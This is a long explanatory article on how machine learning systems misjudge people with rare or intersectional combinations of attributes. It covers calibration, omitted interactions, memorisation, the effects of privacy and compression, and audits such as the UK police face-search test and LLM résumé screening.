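# How machine learning systems treat people with rare combinations of attributes

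## Rare combinations of attributes and the terms needed to study them

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use machine learning models to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. A model can perform well on average, and for women, older people and disabled people considered separately, yet still misjudge older disabled women. A *rare combination* is a set of attributes that few people in the data share, even if each attribute alone is common. Auditors have difficulty checking how a model treats people with rare combinations because they have only a handful of cases to examine.

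A *single-attribute group* is everyone who shares one attribute, such as all women. An *intersectional group* is everyone who shares two or more attributes, such as Black women over 55. Intersectional groups are often small, but some, such as white men under 40, can be large.

### How a model turns attributes into a decision

Suppose a company receives 100,000 job applications and uses a hiring tool to recommend half of the applicants for interview. The tool's developers start from *training data*, in this case records of what past employees put on their applications and whether they did the job well. In the notation of *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, each record is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ lists the attributes and $y$ is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. A learning algorithm uses the records to build a function $r(x)$, the *score*,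 which estimates the probability of a good outcome for someone with attributes $x$. The tool recommends everyone whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. The best threshold is one half if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but this company set its threshold to split the applicants evenly.

The perfect score would work like a lookup table with a row for every possible combination of attributes, each showing the share of people with that combination who did well. No company can fill in this table, because the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of attributes, leaving most rows with few records or none. A learning algorithm fills in those rows by extending patterns from rows with many records, so the accuracy of its score for an applicant with a rare combination depends on whether those patterns hold for her.

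Auditors describe the results with a few rates. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 50% for the applicants as a whole. The *false negative rate* is the share the tool turns down among people who would have done the job well. The *false positive rate* is the share it recommends among people who would have done it badly. The meaning of these two error rates depends on which outcome the developers label positive. In lending, developers often label default positive, so a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the model flags as a risk.

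An auditor can compute selection rates from the tool's output alone. Error rates also require the true outcome, and a company never observes how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) that establishing the true outcome costs money even where it is possible, so audit data tend to be scarce before anyone divides them into groups.

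*Calibration* means that about 30% of the people given a score of 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score. A score can be calibrated for a whole group but not for a subgroup within it. Suppose 1,000 job applicants score 30% and 300 of them would do well, so the score is calibrated at that value. Ten of the 1,000 might share a rare combination of attributes, and eight of those ten might do well. The other 990 then include 292 who would do well, or 29.5%, and nobody looking only at the total would notice that the score was far too low for the ten.

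Checking calibration within each group helps, but a model can pass that check and still treat people badly. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of assigning every member of a group the group's average score. These scores are perfectly calibrated for the group but too low for its strongest members. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within every group in a specified collection, where groups may overlap.

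### Where the idea of intersectionality comes from

The idea of intersectionality comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined how American courts had handled discrimination suits by Black women under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. She argued that courts considered race and sex separately, using Black men's experience as the standard for race discrimination and white women's experience as the standard for sex discrimination. The law therefore protected Black women only where their experience matched that of one of these groups.

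Her first case is a suit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it laid off workers by seniority in a recession, every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled for the company. On the sex claim, the court reasoned that General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the company. They objected that this would defeat their purpose, because they were suing specifically as Black women. The court would not let them combine the two grounds because it feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

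An appeals court upheld the ruling on seniority in 1977, but for a different reason. The Supreme Court had meanwhile held that neutral seniority systems are lawful even if they carry forward discrimination from before the Act. The case is famous for the district court's reasoning, and an auditor who counts women and Black workers separately can make the same mistake. The plant employed people from both groups, so neither count would have shown that for years it employed no Black women.

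Small numbers had already caused trouble in court. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1983, a Black woman alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. The court refused to let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. As Crenshaw explains, that left Moore with statistics on Black women alone. Black women had held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts in the years at issue, and none of the jobs in the top five labour grades. The court said that promoting two Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and it would not infer discrimination from a gap that small.

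Crenshaw cites a 1980 appeals decision that, unlike the Missouri ruling, protected Black women as a distinct group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, later took the same position. Under the EEOC's *Section 15 Race and Color Discrimination* (2006), an employer may not discriminate against African American women even if it treats white women and African American men fairly. The same passage covers race combined with disability and race combined with age. The manual is guidance and does not bind courts.

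Computer scientists use "intersectional" more narrowly than Crenshaw did. She argued that Black women's experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism. A data set can list every combination of race and sex in one column, but *Classification* cautions that this formal step does not address the distinctive disadvantages of people in those combinations.

### Twelve applicants out of 100,000

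The court in Missouri was at least right to worry about how many groups combinations of attributes can create. Two sexes, seven ethnic groups, five age bands and disability status (yes or no) make 2 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 140 groups. An auditor who also counts the groups defined by only two or three of these attributes, such as women over 55, has 415 intersectional groups to examine. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the 140. Himmelreich and colleagues reach 2,592 groups for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, without counting age.

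If the 100,000 applicants spread evenly over 140 groups, each group would have about 714 people. They don't. Suppose that half of the applicants are women, 15% are over 55, 8% have a disability and 2% belong to a particular ethnic group. None of these single-attribute groups is tiny; the smallest has 2,000 people in it. If the traits are independent of one another, the number of applicants with all four is

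$$100{,}000 \times 0.50 \times 0.15 \times 0.08 \times 0.02 = 12.$$

The *group mass*, meaning the group's share of the whole population, is 0.012%. Treating the attributes as independent is a simplification, because disability becomes more common with age. If 20% of the older women in this ethnic group had a disability, instead of 8%, the group would have 30 members. The example uses 8% to keep the arithmetic simple.

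The tool recommends 3 of the 12, a selection rate of 25%, which is half the rate for applicants overall. This gap barely affects the single-attribute figures. If the tool had recommended 6 of the 12, the selection rate would have risen by 3 in 50,000, or 0.006 percentage points, for all women and by 0.15 points for the ethnic group as a whole. The low rate among the 12 may be due to chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range they compute from a sample using a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%.

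Twelve is also an accident of stopping at four attributes. With a few more, almost everyone is alone. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, studied this as a privacy problem: how likely is it that a record in an anonymised data set could belong to only one person? If a share $p$ of a population of $n$ people has some combination, the chance that a given person with it is the only one is

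$$(1-p)^{\,n-1}.$$

For the twelve applicants, this chance is about 6 in a million. If we divide them among fifty home districts of equal size, the expected number per district falls to 0.24, and the chance that any given one of these women is the only such applicant from her district is 79%.

Adding attributes shrinks groups just as fast in real populations. In a sample of 3 million Americans, Rocher and colleagues found that date of birth, area of residence, marital status and gender singled out 78.7%. They estimate that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. In a small enough area, two attributes can single out many people. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), 44% of the US population has a unique combination of sex and age in years within their census block, the smallest area for which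 the census publishes counts.

Whether a combination is rare therefore depends on which attributes are listed. If the list is long enough, everyone has a rare combination, and the model's treatment of each one can't be tested because its accuracy in a group of one is either 0% or 100%. How finely the list divides each attribute matters as much as its length. The twelve women stay in one group when age is divided into five bands, but would be split into smaller groups if age were listed in years.

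### Rare, under-represented, unusual or unrecorded

People use "rare" for four different conditions. One person can be in several of them at once, but they call for different remedies.

A combination can be rare in the population itself. An extreme case is William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts whose medical records a researcher identified in an anonymised data set in the 1990s. Rocher and colleagues put the chance that his postal code, birth date and sex were unique to him at 58%. Adding the fact that he had five children raises it to 99.7%. Collecting more data would almost certainly not find anyone else who matches him on all four attributes, so predictions about him have to rely on people who resemble him less closely.

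Other combinations are common in the population but rare in the training data. Many Black women lived in and around St. Louis in the early 1960s, but a hiring model trained on the General Motors plant's records from before 1964 would have had no examples of Black women doing the job. Himmelreich and colleagues warn that disadvantaged groups in particular tend to be under-represented, so a group that looks negligible in a data set may be large in absolute numbers. More data would help, but a company that has never hired anyone from a group will not have that data in its own records.

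A group can also be common and well represented in the data but have an unusual link between traits and outcome. Tall people are an example. The body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and *Classification* treats it as a simple risk score for diabetes with a threshold at 30. The index tends to overstate the risk for taller people. Someone who is 1.65 m tall and weighs 75 kg has an index of 27.5. If that body were enlarged to 1.85 m with the same proportions, its weight would grow with the cube of its height, to about 106 kg, and its index would rise to 30.9, above the threshold. More records of tall people would not correct this error, because the formula is fixed, but a model that estimated diabetes rates separately for each height and weight could.

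An attribute may also be missing from the records. The EEOC's manual lists Arabs among the people whom Title VII protects from race discrimination, but the federal data collection categories it lists are five races (American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and White) and one ethnicity, Hispanic or Latino. An employer that classified applicants' race and ethnicity this way could not compute a selection rate for Arab women, however many applied.

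A model's scores can depend on an attribute that its data doesn't record, because many clues that are nearly useless alone can together predict which group a person belongs to. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. A visit to one website is only slightly more common among women, but hundreds of such visits make it feasible to infer gender. A hiring tool with access to names, languages and schools could therefore score Arab women differently without any field for ethnicity, and an auditor with only the official categories could not detect this.

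## Why a model may misjudge people it has seldom seen in training

A hiring tool can misjudge someone with a rare combination of attributes for several unrelated reasons. An auditor needs to know which one applies, because more training records would correct some of these errors but not others.

### A tiny group barely affects average error

Learning algorithms are usually designed to minimize average error on the training data. A common measure is the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared differences between each person's score and their outcome (1 or 0). Each person counts equally, so a group's influence is proportional to its size.

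Suppose that 60% of applicants with neither of two traits would do a job well, compared with 50% of those who have just one of the traits and 70% of those who have both. A model with one effect per trait starts at 60%, takes off 10 points for each trait, and predicts about 40% for people with both. The missing 30 points are an *interaction*, the amount by which the joint effect of two traits differs from the sum of their separate effects. If 0.4% of the people in the data have both traits, the mistake adds

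$$0.004 \times (0.70 - 0.40)^2 = 0.00036$$

to the mean squared error. Even a model that knew every true rate would have an error of about 0.24, because a rate of 60% can't tell anyone which 60 of 100 applicants will do well. A developer choosing between a model with the interaction and one without it would be comparing 0.2400 with 0.2404.

More records would not help this model, because it has no term for the combination of traits. Among 100,000 applicants, 400 would have both traits, enough to show that their success rate is nearer 70% than 40%. A more flexible model could represent this difference, but doing so could improve its overall accuracy very little. This may be how a whole group ends up with the same score, a problem Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn about. A lender's algorithm can improve its overall accuracy more by learning to tell good borrowers from bad ones outside a group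 that seldom repays than within it.

To find an omitted interaction, an auditor can compare the true success rate of people who have both traits with the rate that the separate effects predict. Many audits instead flag a combination when it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. That rule would flag a true rate of 40% for people with both traits, even though the separate effects predict exactly that rate. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tried the rule on 150 artificial data sets built to contain no interactions. With a standard significance test, it flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs of attribute values. Their own method, which measures the distance from the additive prediction, flagged an average of 0.09.

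Rahul and colleagues then asked 13 open language models to rate the personalities of 10,000 fictional Indians. Their method flagged 3.0% of the pairs, most prominently gender identity with sexual orientation. An interaction in a model's answers shows that the model treats a combination differently, which may or may not be a mistake. The hiring model in the example would pass this test because its scores contain no interaction. An auditor would find its error only by comparing the scores with real outcomes.

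### Features that mean something else for some people

Among applicants in general, a two-year career gap may predict worse job performance, perhaps because some people with gaps lost their last job for poor work. A disabled woman who took two years off for surgery and recovery has the same gap for a different reason, but a model that gives career gaps the same weight for everyone lowers her score by the same amount. An auditor with enough cases can check whether disabled women with gaps perform worse than disabled women without them. If both groups perform equally well but the women with gaps score lower, the model has applied a pattern from other people to them.

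A deaf applicant's accent can cause an error before the scoring step. Suppose a tool transcribes video interviews and scores the transcripts. Speech recognition makes more errors with some voices than others, and if it garbles her answers, the scoring model scores words she never said. Adding an effect for deafness to that model could raise her score by a fixed amount but could not recover her answers. The auditor can locate the fault by having people transcribe the recordings and scoring those transcripts instead.

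Researchers often study misleading features with Waterbirds, a set of images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) explains that this imbalance makes it hard for a model to recognise birds against the unusual background. One classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly identified 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land, which is close to chance. The same paper reports results for a model that detects toxic online comments. That model did worst on harmless comments in the "black" identity group, classifying only 44.0% of them correctly.

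Some training methods aim to raise accuracy for whichever group the model is least accurate for, but their success can depend on who makes up that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the composition of the minority group in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the worst-group accuracy of one such method fell by about 34.7%. Similarly, a hiring model that a developer has corrected for disabled women as a whole could still be inaccurate for older disabled women.

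### Combinations the model has never seen

Suppose the training data contain nobody with both traits. The additive model still predicts 40%. A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, might use only the first trait and predict 50%. Both models fit the available records equally well, and both are wrong if the true rate is 70%. When equally accurate models disagree about a person, the auditor has a hint that the data are insufficient to determine the right prediction for her.

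A data set with 40 yes-or-no attributes would need more than a trillion samples to include every combination, according to *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025). In the paper's example, the training set has blond men, non-blond men and non-blond women, but no blond women. When prompted for the missing combination, standard image generators got the gender wrong or blended the two attributes incorrectly.

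*Compositional generalisation* is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. In experiments reported in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), image models were almost perfect on the combinations they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped by 60–80% on new ones. Training on many more images of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but training on more varied combinations helped. If hiring data behave similarly, another 100,000 records from the same mix of employees would help an applicant with a rare combination of attributes less than a smaller number of records of people with combinations the company lacks.

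The design of the model matters too. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and proposed an architecture that handles unseen combinations significantly better with hardly any extra parameters. However, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which studied tasks that chain simple operations such as sorting and filtering, concludes that many reported successes may be artefacts of how the test sets are chosen. Researchers often divide the possible chains into training and test sets at random, without knowing how different the test chains are from the training ones.

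An auditor who can retrain a model can test extrapolation directly by leaving out of the training data a combination that has some records. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) used this design for a model that generates chest X-rays. Its developers removed the eight rarest combinations of age, ethnicity and sex, such as Black women over 80, from about 62,000 training images. Each combination had fewer than 380 images. The model then generated images for those groups. Nobody can run this test for a combination with no records, so the auditor has to assume that the withheld groups resemble the missing ones.

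### When separate effects do add up

If the true success rate for people with both traits had been 40%, the additive model would have predicted it correctly without any examples of such people. An additive model comes close to this in American opinion surveys. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, analysed 15 surveys from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. To predict how Black Republicans would answer a question, for example, they added the share of Black respondents choosing each answer to the share of Republicans choosing it, then subtracted the share of the whole population choosing it.

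Across all the pairs of traits examined, about 6% of a group's members would have had to change their answers to match the prediction. That is less than the typical difference between two random halves of the same group. For this kind of question, data on the two larger groups is nearly as good as data on the combination.

The finding concerns the opinions of groups in one country, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that interactions between attributes could still matter for predicting individual outcomes. Employers' treatment of people with a combination of attributes can also differ sharply from the sum of each attribute's separate effect, as when General Motors employed women and Black workers but no Black women.

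Large pretrained models have a further advantage. Their training data include each attribute in many settings, and a model that represents attributes separately can combine them for a person whose combination is new. That would fit the finding that varied training data improve generalisation. It does not guarantee that a particular decision will be right, because a model can represent "deaf" and "career gap" accurately and still have no evidence on how deaf people with career gaps perform in a given job.

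### Memorising rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that for some data the most accurate model has to memorise individual training records. Developers usually try to prevent this, on the view that memorised details don't help with new cases. Feldman treats a population as a *long-tailed* distribution, a mixture of a few common subpopulations and many rare ones. In a data set of $n$ records, some subpopulations appear exactly once. A lone record might come from a subpopulation that makes up about one in $n$ of the population, in which case similar people are likely to turn up later, or from one so rare that the model will never encounter it again. The algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, so it can make accurate predictions for people in the first only by memorising records of both kinds.

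Feldman defines how far an algorithm $A$ memorises record $i$ of data set $S$ as

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the chance that the trained model $h$ gets the record right. The second is the chance that a model retrained without the record gets it right. His numerical example has 50,000 records and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank. About 17% of the records are the only one from their subpopulation. An algorithm that fits these records poorly has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

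*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, lists two assumptions behind the argument, that rare subpopulations together make up a substantial part of the data, perhaps 5–10%, and that few labels are wrong. The survey describes the argument's relevance to more typical data sets as unclear. Hiring data also fit the argument badly because Feldman's basic model gives everyone in a subpopulation the same label, but people with identical attributes do not all perform equally well. If a company's only record of an older disabled woman is of someone who did the job badly, a model that memorises it will underrate every similar applicant, even if 70% of them would succeed. Feldman's extension to unreliable labels partly allows for this, since the benefit of memorising shrinks as the label becomes less reliable.

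An auditor can look for memorisation by deleting one or two training records, retraining the model, and checking whether scores change for people who resemble those in the deleted records. If the scores change a lot, the model's treatment of the group depends on very few people.

### How regularisation, privacy and compression affect rare groups

Anything that limits memorisation should, on Feldman's account, cost rare subpopulations the most. *Regularisation* is a penalty on complexity that developers add to the training error. Suppose the developer of the hiring model includes a term $\beta$ for people with both traits and a penalty of $\lambda\beta^2$. With the other effects held fixed, the model learns

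$$\hat\beta = 0.30 \times \frac{m}{m+\lambda},$$

where $m$ is the group mass. If $\lambda$ is 0.004 and the group is 0.4% of the data, the model learns 15 of the 30 points. For a group that makes up 40% of the data, the same penalty would cost less than a third of a point.

*Differential privacy* guarantees that a trained model would have been almost the same without any one person's record. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how much the model could differ, and smaller values give stronger privacy. In its basic form, the guarantee caps Feldman's measure of memorisation at $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is 46 percentage points when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 5 points when it is 0.1.

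Developers commonly make training differentially private by limiting, or *clipping*, how far each record can move the model and then adding random noise. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that smaller groups often lose accuracy under private training, and that clipping can suppress the corrections their records would have made. The paper's method reduces this harm by setting a minimum for the clipping limit.

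Private training does not always harm small groups most. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding that it hurt under-represented groups disproportionately, but finds that the effect depends on the data. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), some of the largest losses fell on privileged subgroups. One such subgroup, in the criminal justice data set COMPAS, lost up to 49% of its accuracy. It was also under-represented, so rarity may have mattered more than social disadvantage. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that fitting a separate model to each group generally made the quality of synthetic data more even across groups, but put the minority at a disadvantage under strong privacy protection.

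Developers also compress models to make them cheaper to run. *Pruning* removes parts of the network, and *quantisation* stores its numbers less precisely. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed two of the 32 layers that process sound in a speech recognition system. The share of words it got wrong fell from 21.6% to 21.1% overall but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers. Removing eight layers widened the gap in this share between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. The study cannot show that rarity was the cause, because the training recordings have no information on ethnicity.

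The effect of compression depends on the method. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026), which also studied speech recognition, found that pruning widened gaps between groups, while distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, narrowed the gap between accents. Quantisation fell in between. For language models, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that stronger quantisation made generated answers more likely to favour particular subgroups.

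One result runs against Feldman's prediction. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three language models and tested their knowledge of common and obscure facts. Before compression, the models knew fewer obscure facts than common ones, but on one of the two tests they kept a larger proportion of the obscure facts they knew. The pattern was less consistent on the other. The obscure questions that small models answer correctly may be the ones they can guess from general patterns, without memorisation.

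Wu and colleagues also found that after one form of quantisation, a model's preference for stereotypical answers rose by about 6 percentage points on questions about men and fell by about 4 on questions about women, so the overall score barely changed and did not reveal either shift. Auditors can check for such effects by testing a model on the same people before and after compression and comparing the results for each group.

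### Labels that repeat a past misjudgement

Sometimes a model fits its training records well, but the records are wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 older disabled women do a job well, but their supervisors underrate 20 of the 70 and record only 50 successes. A model trained on these ratings gives the group an average score of 50%. If an auditor tests the model against the same ratings, its scores look perfectly calibrated. A larger sample of such ratings only makes the wrong figure more precise.

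Hébert-Johnson and colleagues distinguish bias in the data from bias that a learning algorithm adds, and multicalibration addresses only bias from the algorithm. If the data are supervisors' ratings, for example, an auditor who wants to detect bias in them needs a measure of performance that the supervisors did not produce, such as sales figures or a blind assessment of work samples. Even these measures can be unfair if, for instance, managers gave women less promising customers.

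### Language models and people who defy stereotypes

Companies and researchers sometimes ask a language model to answer as a particular kind of person would, for example to test a survey cheaply. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) call a persona *incongruous* if one of its traits makes another less likely, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. Even so, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative in a Pew survey held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

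Liu and colleagues prompted seven models to express a given view as a particular persona, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the resulting statements supported that view. The models were 9.7% less likely to produce the assigned view when it was unusual for the persona, and they sometimes produced the stereotypical view instead. For political personas, GPT-3.5 produced the assigned view every time when it was typical, but 83.5% of the time when it was unusual. It showed no such gap on gender. These models are now several generations old.

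Later studies find that models still fail to reproduce much of a persona. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models personas with 26 attributes and asked for self-introductions. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned gender, 30% age and 23% social class. In extreme cases a model refused to play the persona. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of real survey respondents, including people with views unusual for their background. Small open models predicted 27–29% of the answers correctly from a prompt alone, and 38–41% after additional training. These figures combine typical and unusual respondents, so they show weak simulation in general but not whether the models did worse on unusual people.

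Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, personas with two traits and compared the simulated answers with those of real respondents to Pew surveys. In 75–82% of cases, the errors looked more like those the model made for one of the traits alone than like a combination of both. For GPT-4o-mini, the model they examined most closely, this figure would have been about 40% if it had combined the traits perfectly and 84% if it had always ignored one. The models ignored race and religion most often, although these traits shaped real opinions most.

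Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the models did no worse on rare personas, such as Republican atheists, than on typical ones after subtracting the error expected from small samples. Before this correction, the simulations had also seemed least accurate for rare personas. Surveys contain few such people, so the real figures are uncertain and even a perfect simulation would appear inaccurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that earlier reports of worse performance on rare personas may come from the same noise. That explanation fits Liu and colleagues' result poorly, because they tested whether a model followed an explicit instruction and did not compare its statements with a small group's answers.

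An auditor can check without survey data whether a model is ignoring a trait. She asks the model questions about a Black Republican, then removes "Black" from the description and asks them again, repeating this many times. If the answers stay the same on questions where race affects people's opinions, the model is ignoring race.

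## What tests of real systems have found

Researchers have measured large differences in face recognition error rates between intersectional groups. The differences are smaller in hiring tools, and studies disagree about which group the tools treat worst. Nearly all of this evidence is about groups defined by race and gender, with dozens or thousands of members in the test data. Very few studies have tested how models treat people with rarer combinations of attributes.

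### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared results by gender and skin tone. One program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

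Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the photographs, so their combination of traits was not rare in the test. Outsiders could not inspect the programs' training data, so the study measured the gap but did not establish its cause. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to start assessing face recognition software for demographic differences in 2019.

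### A face search used by British police

When British police have a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The software scores how closely each stored photograph resembles the picture and returns the closest ones, excluding any that score below a chosen threshold. If the person isn't in the database, every photograph returned is a false match, and the false positive rate is the share of such searches that return at least one photograph.

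The Home Office commissioned a test of the software, which Cognitec makes. The test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women of three ethnic groups. Scientists counted false matches in searches where the database left out the volunteer's own photograph, and true matches in 3,513 searches where it was included.

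| Group (number of volunteers) | False positive rate at threshold 0.85 | At 0.8 | At 0.75 | True matches found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (86) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 90.5% |
| White women (82) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| Asian men (45) | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 99.0% |
| Asian women (53) | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 96.9% |
| Black men (51) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 83.0% |
| Black women (60) | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 90.1% |

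At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The 5.5% figure is an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. An auditor who compared only ethnic groups would wrongly conclude that searches for Black men often produced false matches.

The result for Black women shows a clear interaction between gender and ethnicity. The rate was 0.0% for white men, 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men, so adding the two separate effects gives only 0.5% for Black women. Among Asian volunteers, by contrast, men had a higher rate than women, though that difference could be due to chance.

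The figure of 9.9% is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women. Its standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary from sample to sample, is 2.6 percentage points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%, all of it far above the rate for Black men. The 590 or so searches for these women were not independent of one another, because each woman appears in about ten photographs and some women's faces probably produced false matches repeatedly. If the searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about half as large.

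A false match can harm someone whose photograph is in the database, because the police may investigate her for someone else's crime. Most of the people the software wrongly matched had the same ethnicity and gender as the person in the picture.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test, but the software then missed 8% of the people who were in the database. It missed Black men most often, though the gap between them and Black women was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The group that fares worst therefore depends on which error the auditor measures.

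The Home Office did not give the threshold that police use in its reply, but said that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software did so in 97.4% of such searches at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8. Police therefore probably use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. The differences between groups were large at those thresholds, but too small to be statistically significant at 0.85.

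The Home Office accepts that the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It says that a trained operator and an investigating officer both check every match and look for other evidence. It has bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation, and has asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

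The laboratory also argues that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than bias in the software. It recalculated the results for a threshold of 0.7 as if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. White men would then make up 29% of the top-ranked false matches, the largest share of any group. Black women would make up 9%, although they account for about 1% of the arrests. This calculation uses the evenly balanced test database, which the real one is unlikely to resemble.

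The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and most of their photographs were sharp and well posed. Results on blurred CCTV images could differ. The software also dates from 2020, and according to Biometric Update, Cognitec has updated it several times since.

### Searching for the worst group of faces

The quality of a photograph can affect a classifier's accuracy differently depending on the traits of the person in it. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) looked for the combination of race, age, lighting, image quality and accessories that gave the lowest accuracy. They trained their own models to classify faces as male or female, so the results do not describe any product in use.

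On the UTKFace data set, one model was 92.34% accurate overall but 65.91% accurate for its worst group, a gap of 26.43 points. The worst single photographic condition was bright lighting, where the model was still 86.59% accurate, so no single condition explains the gap. Gaps were about 21 points on the FairFace data set and about 8 points on CelebA.

Aslam and colleagues left out groups below a minimum size but do not give the minimum. The smallest group that can produce an accuracy of 65.91% has 44 photographs, of which the model would have classified 29 correctly. If the group was that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 78%. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a low accuracy, but the true gap is probably smaller than 26 points, because the lowest result among many small groups tends to reflect chance as well as real difficulty in classifying that group.

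Several training methods narrowed the gap. The most effective method for this model gives extra weight to groups with high error, and it reduced the gap to 16.68 points. About 30% of that improvement came from a fall in overall accuracy. No method worked best on every data set.

### Résumés that differ only in the applicant's identity

In a *paired test*, researchers submit two cases that differ in only one attribute and compare the decisions. They have used this design, or close variants, to test how language models treat job applicants. They give otherwise identical résumés different names, so qualifications cannot explain any consistent difference in the results.

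In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added 120 first names typical of Black men, Black women, white men or white women to 554 résumés, and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They checked whether the four groups appeared equally often among the résumés most similar to the job description.

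White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of these checks, and women's names in 11.1%. Black men did worst, and the models never favoured them over white men, according to the University of Washington (2024). The models preferred Black women to Black men, and this gender gap was much larger than the one among white applicants.

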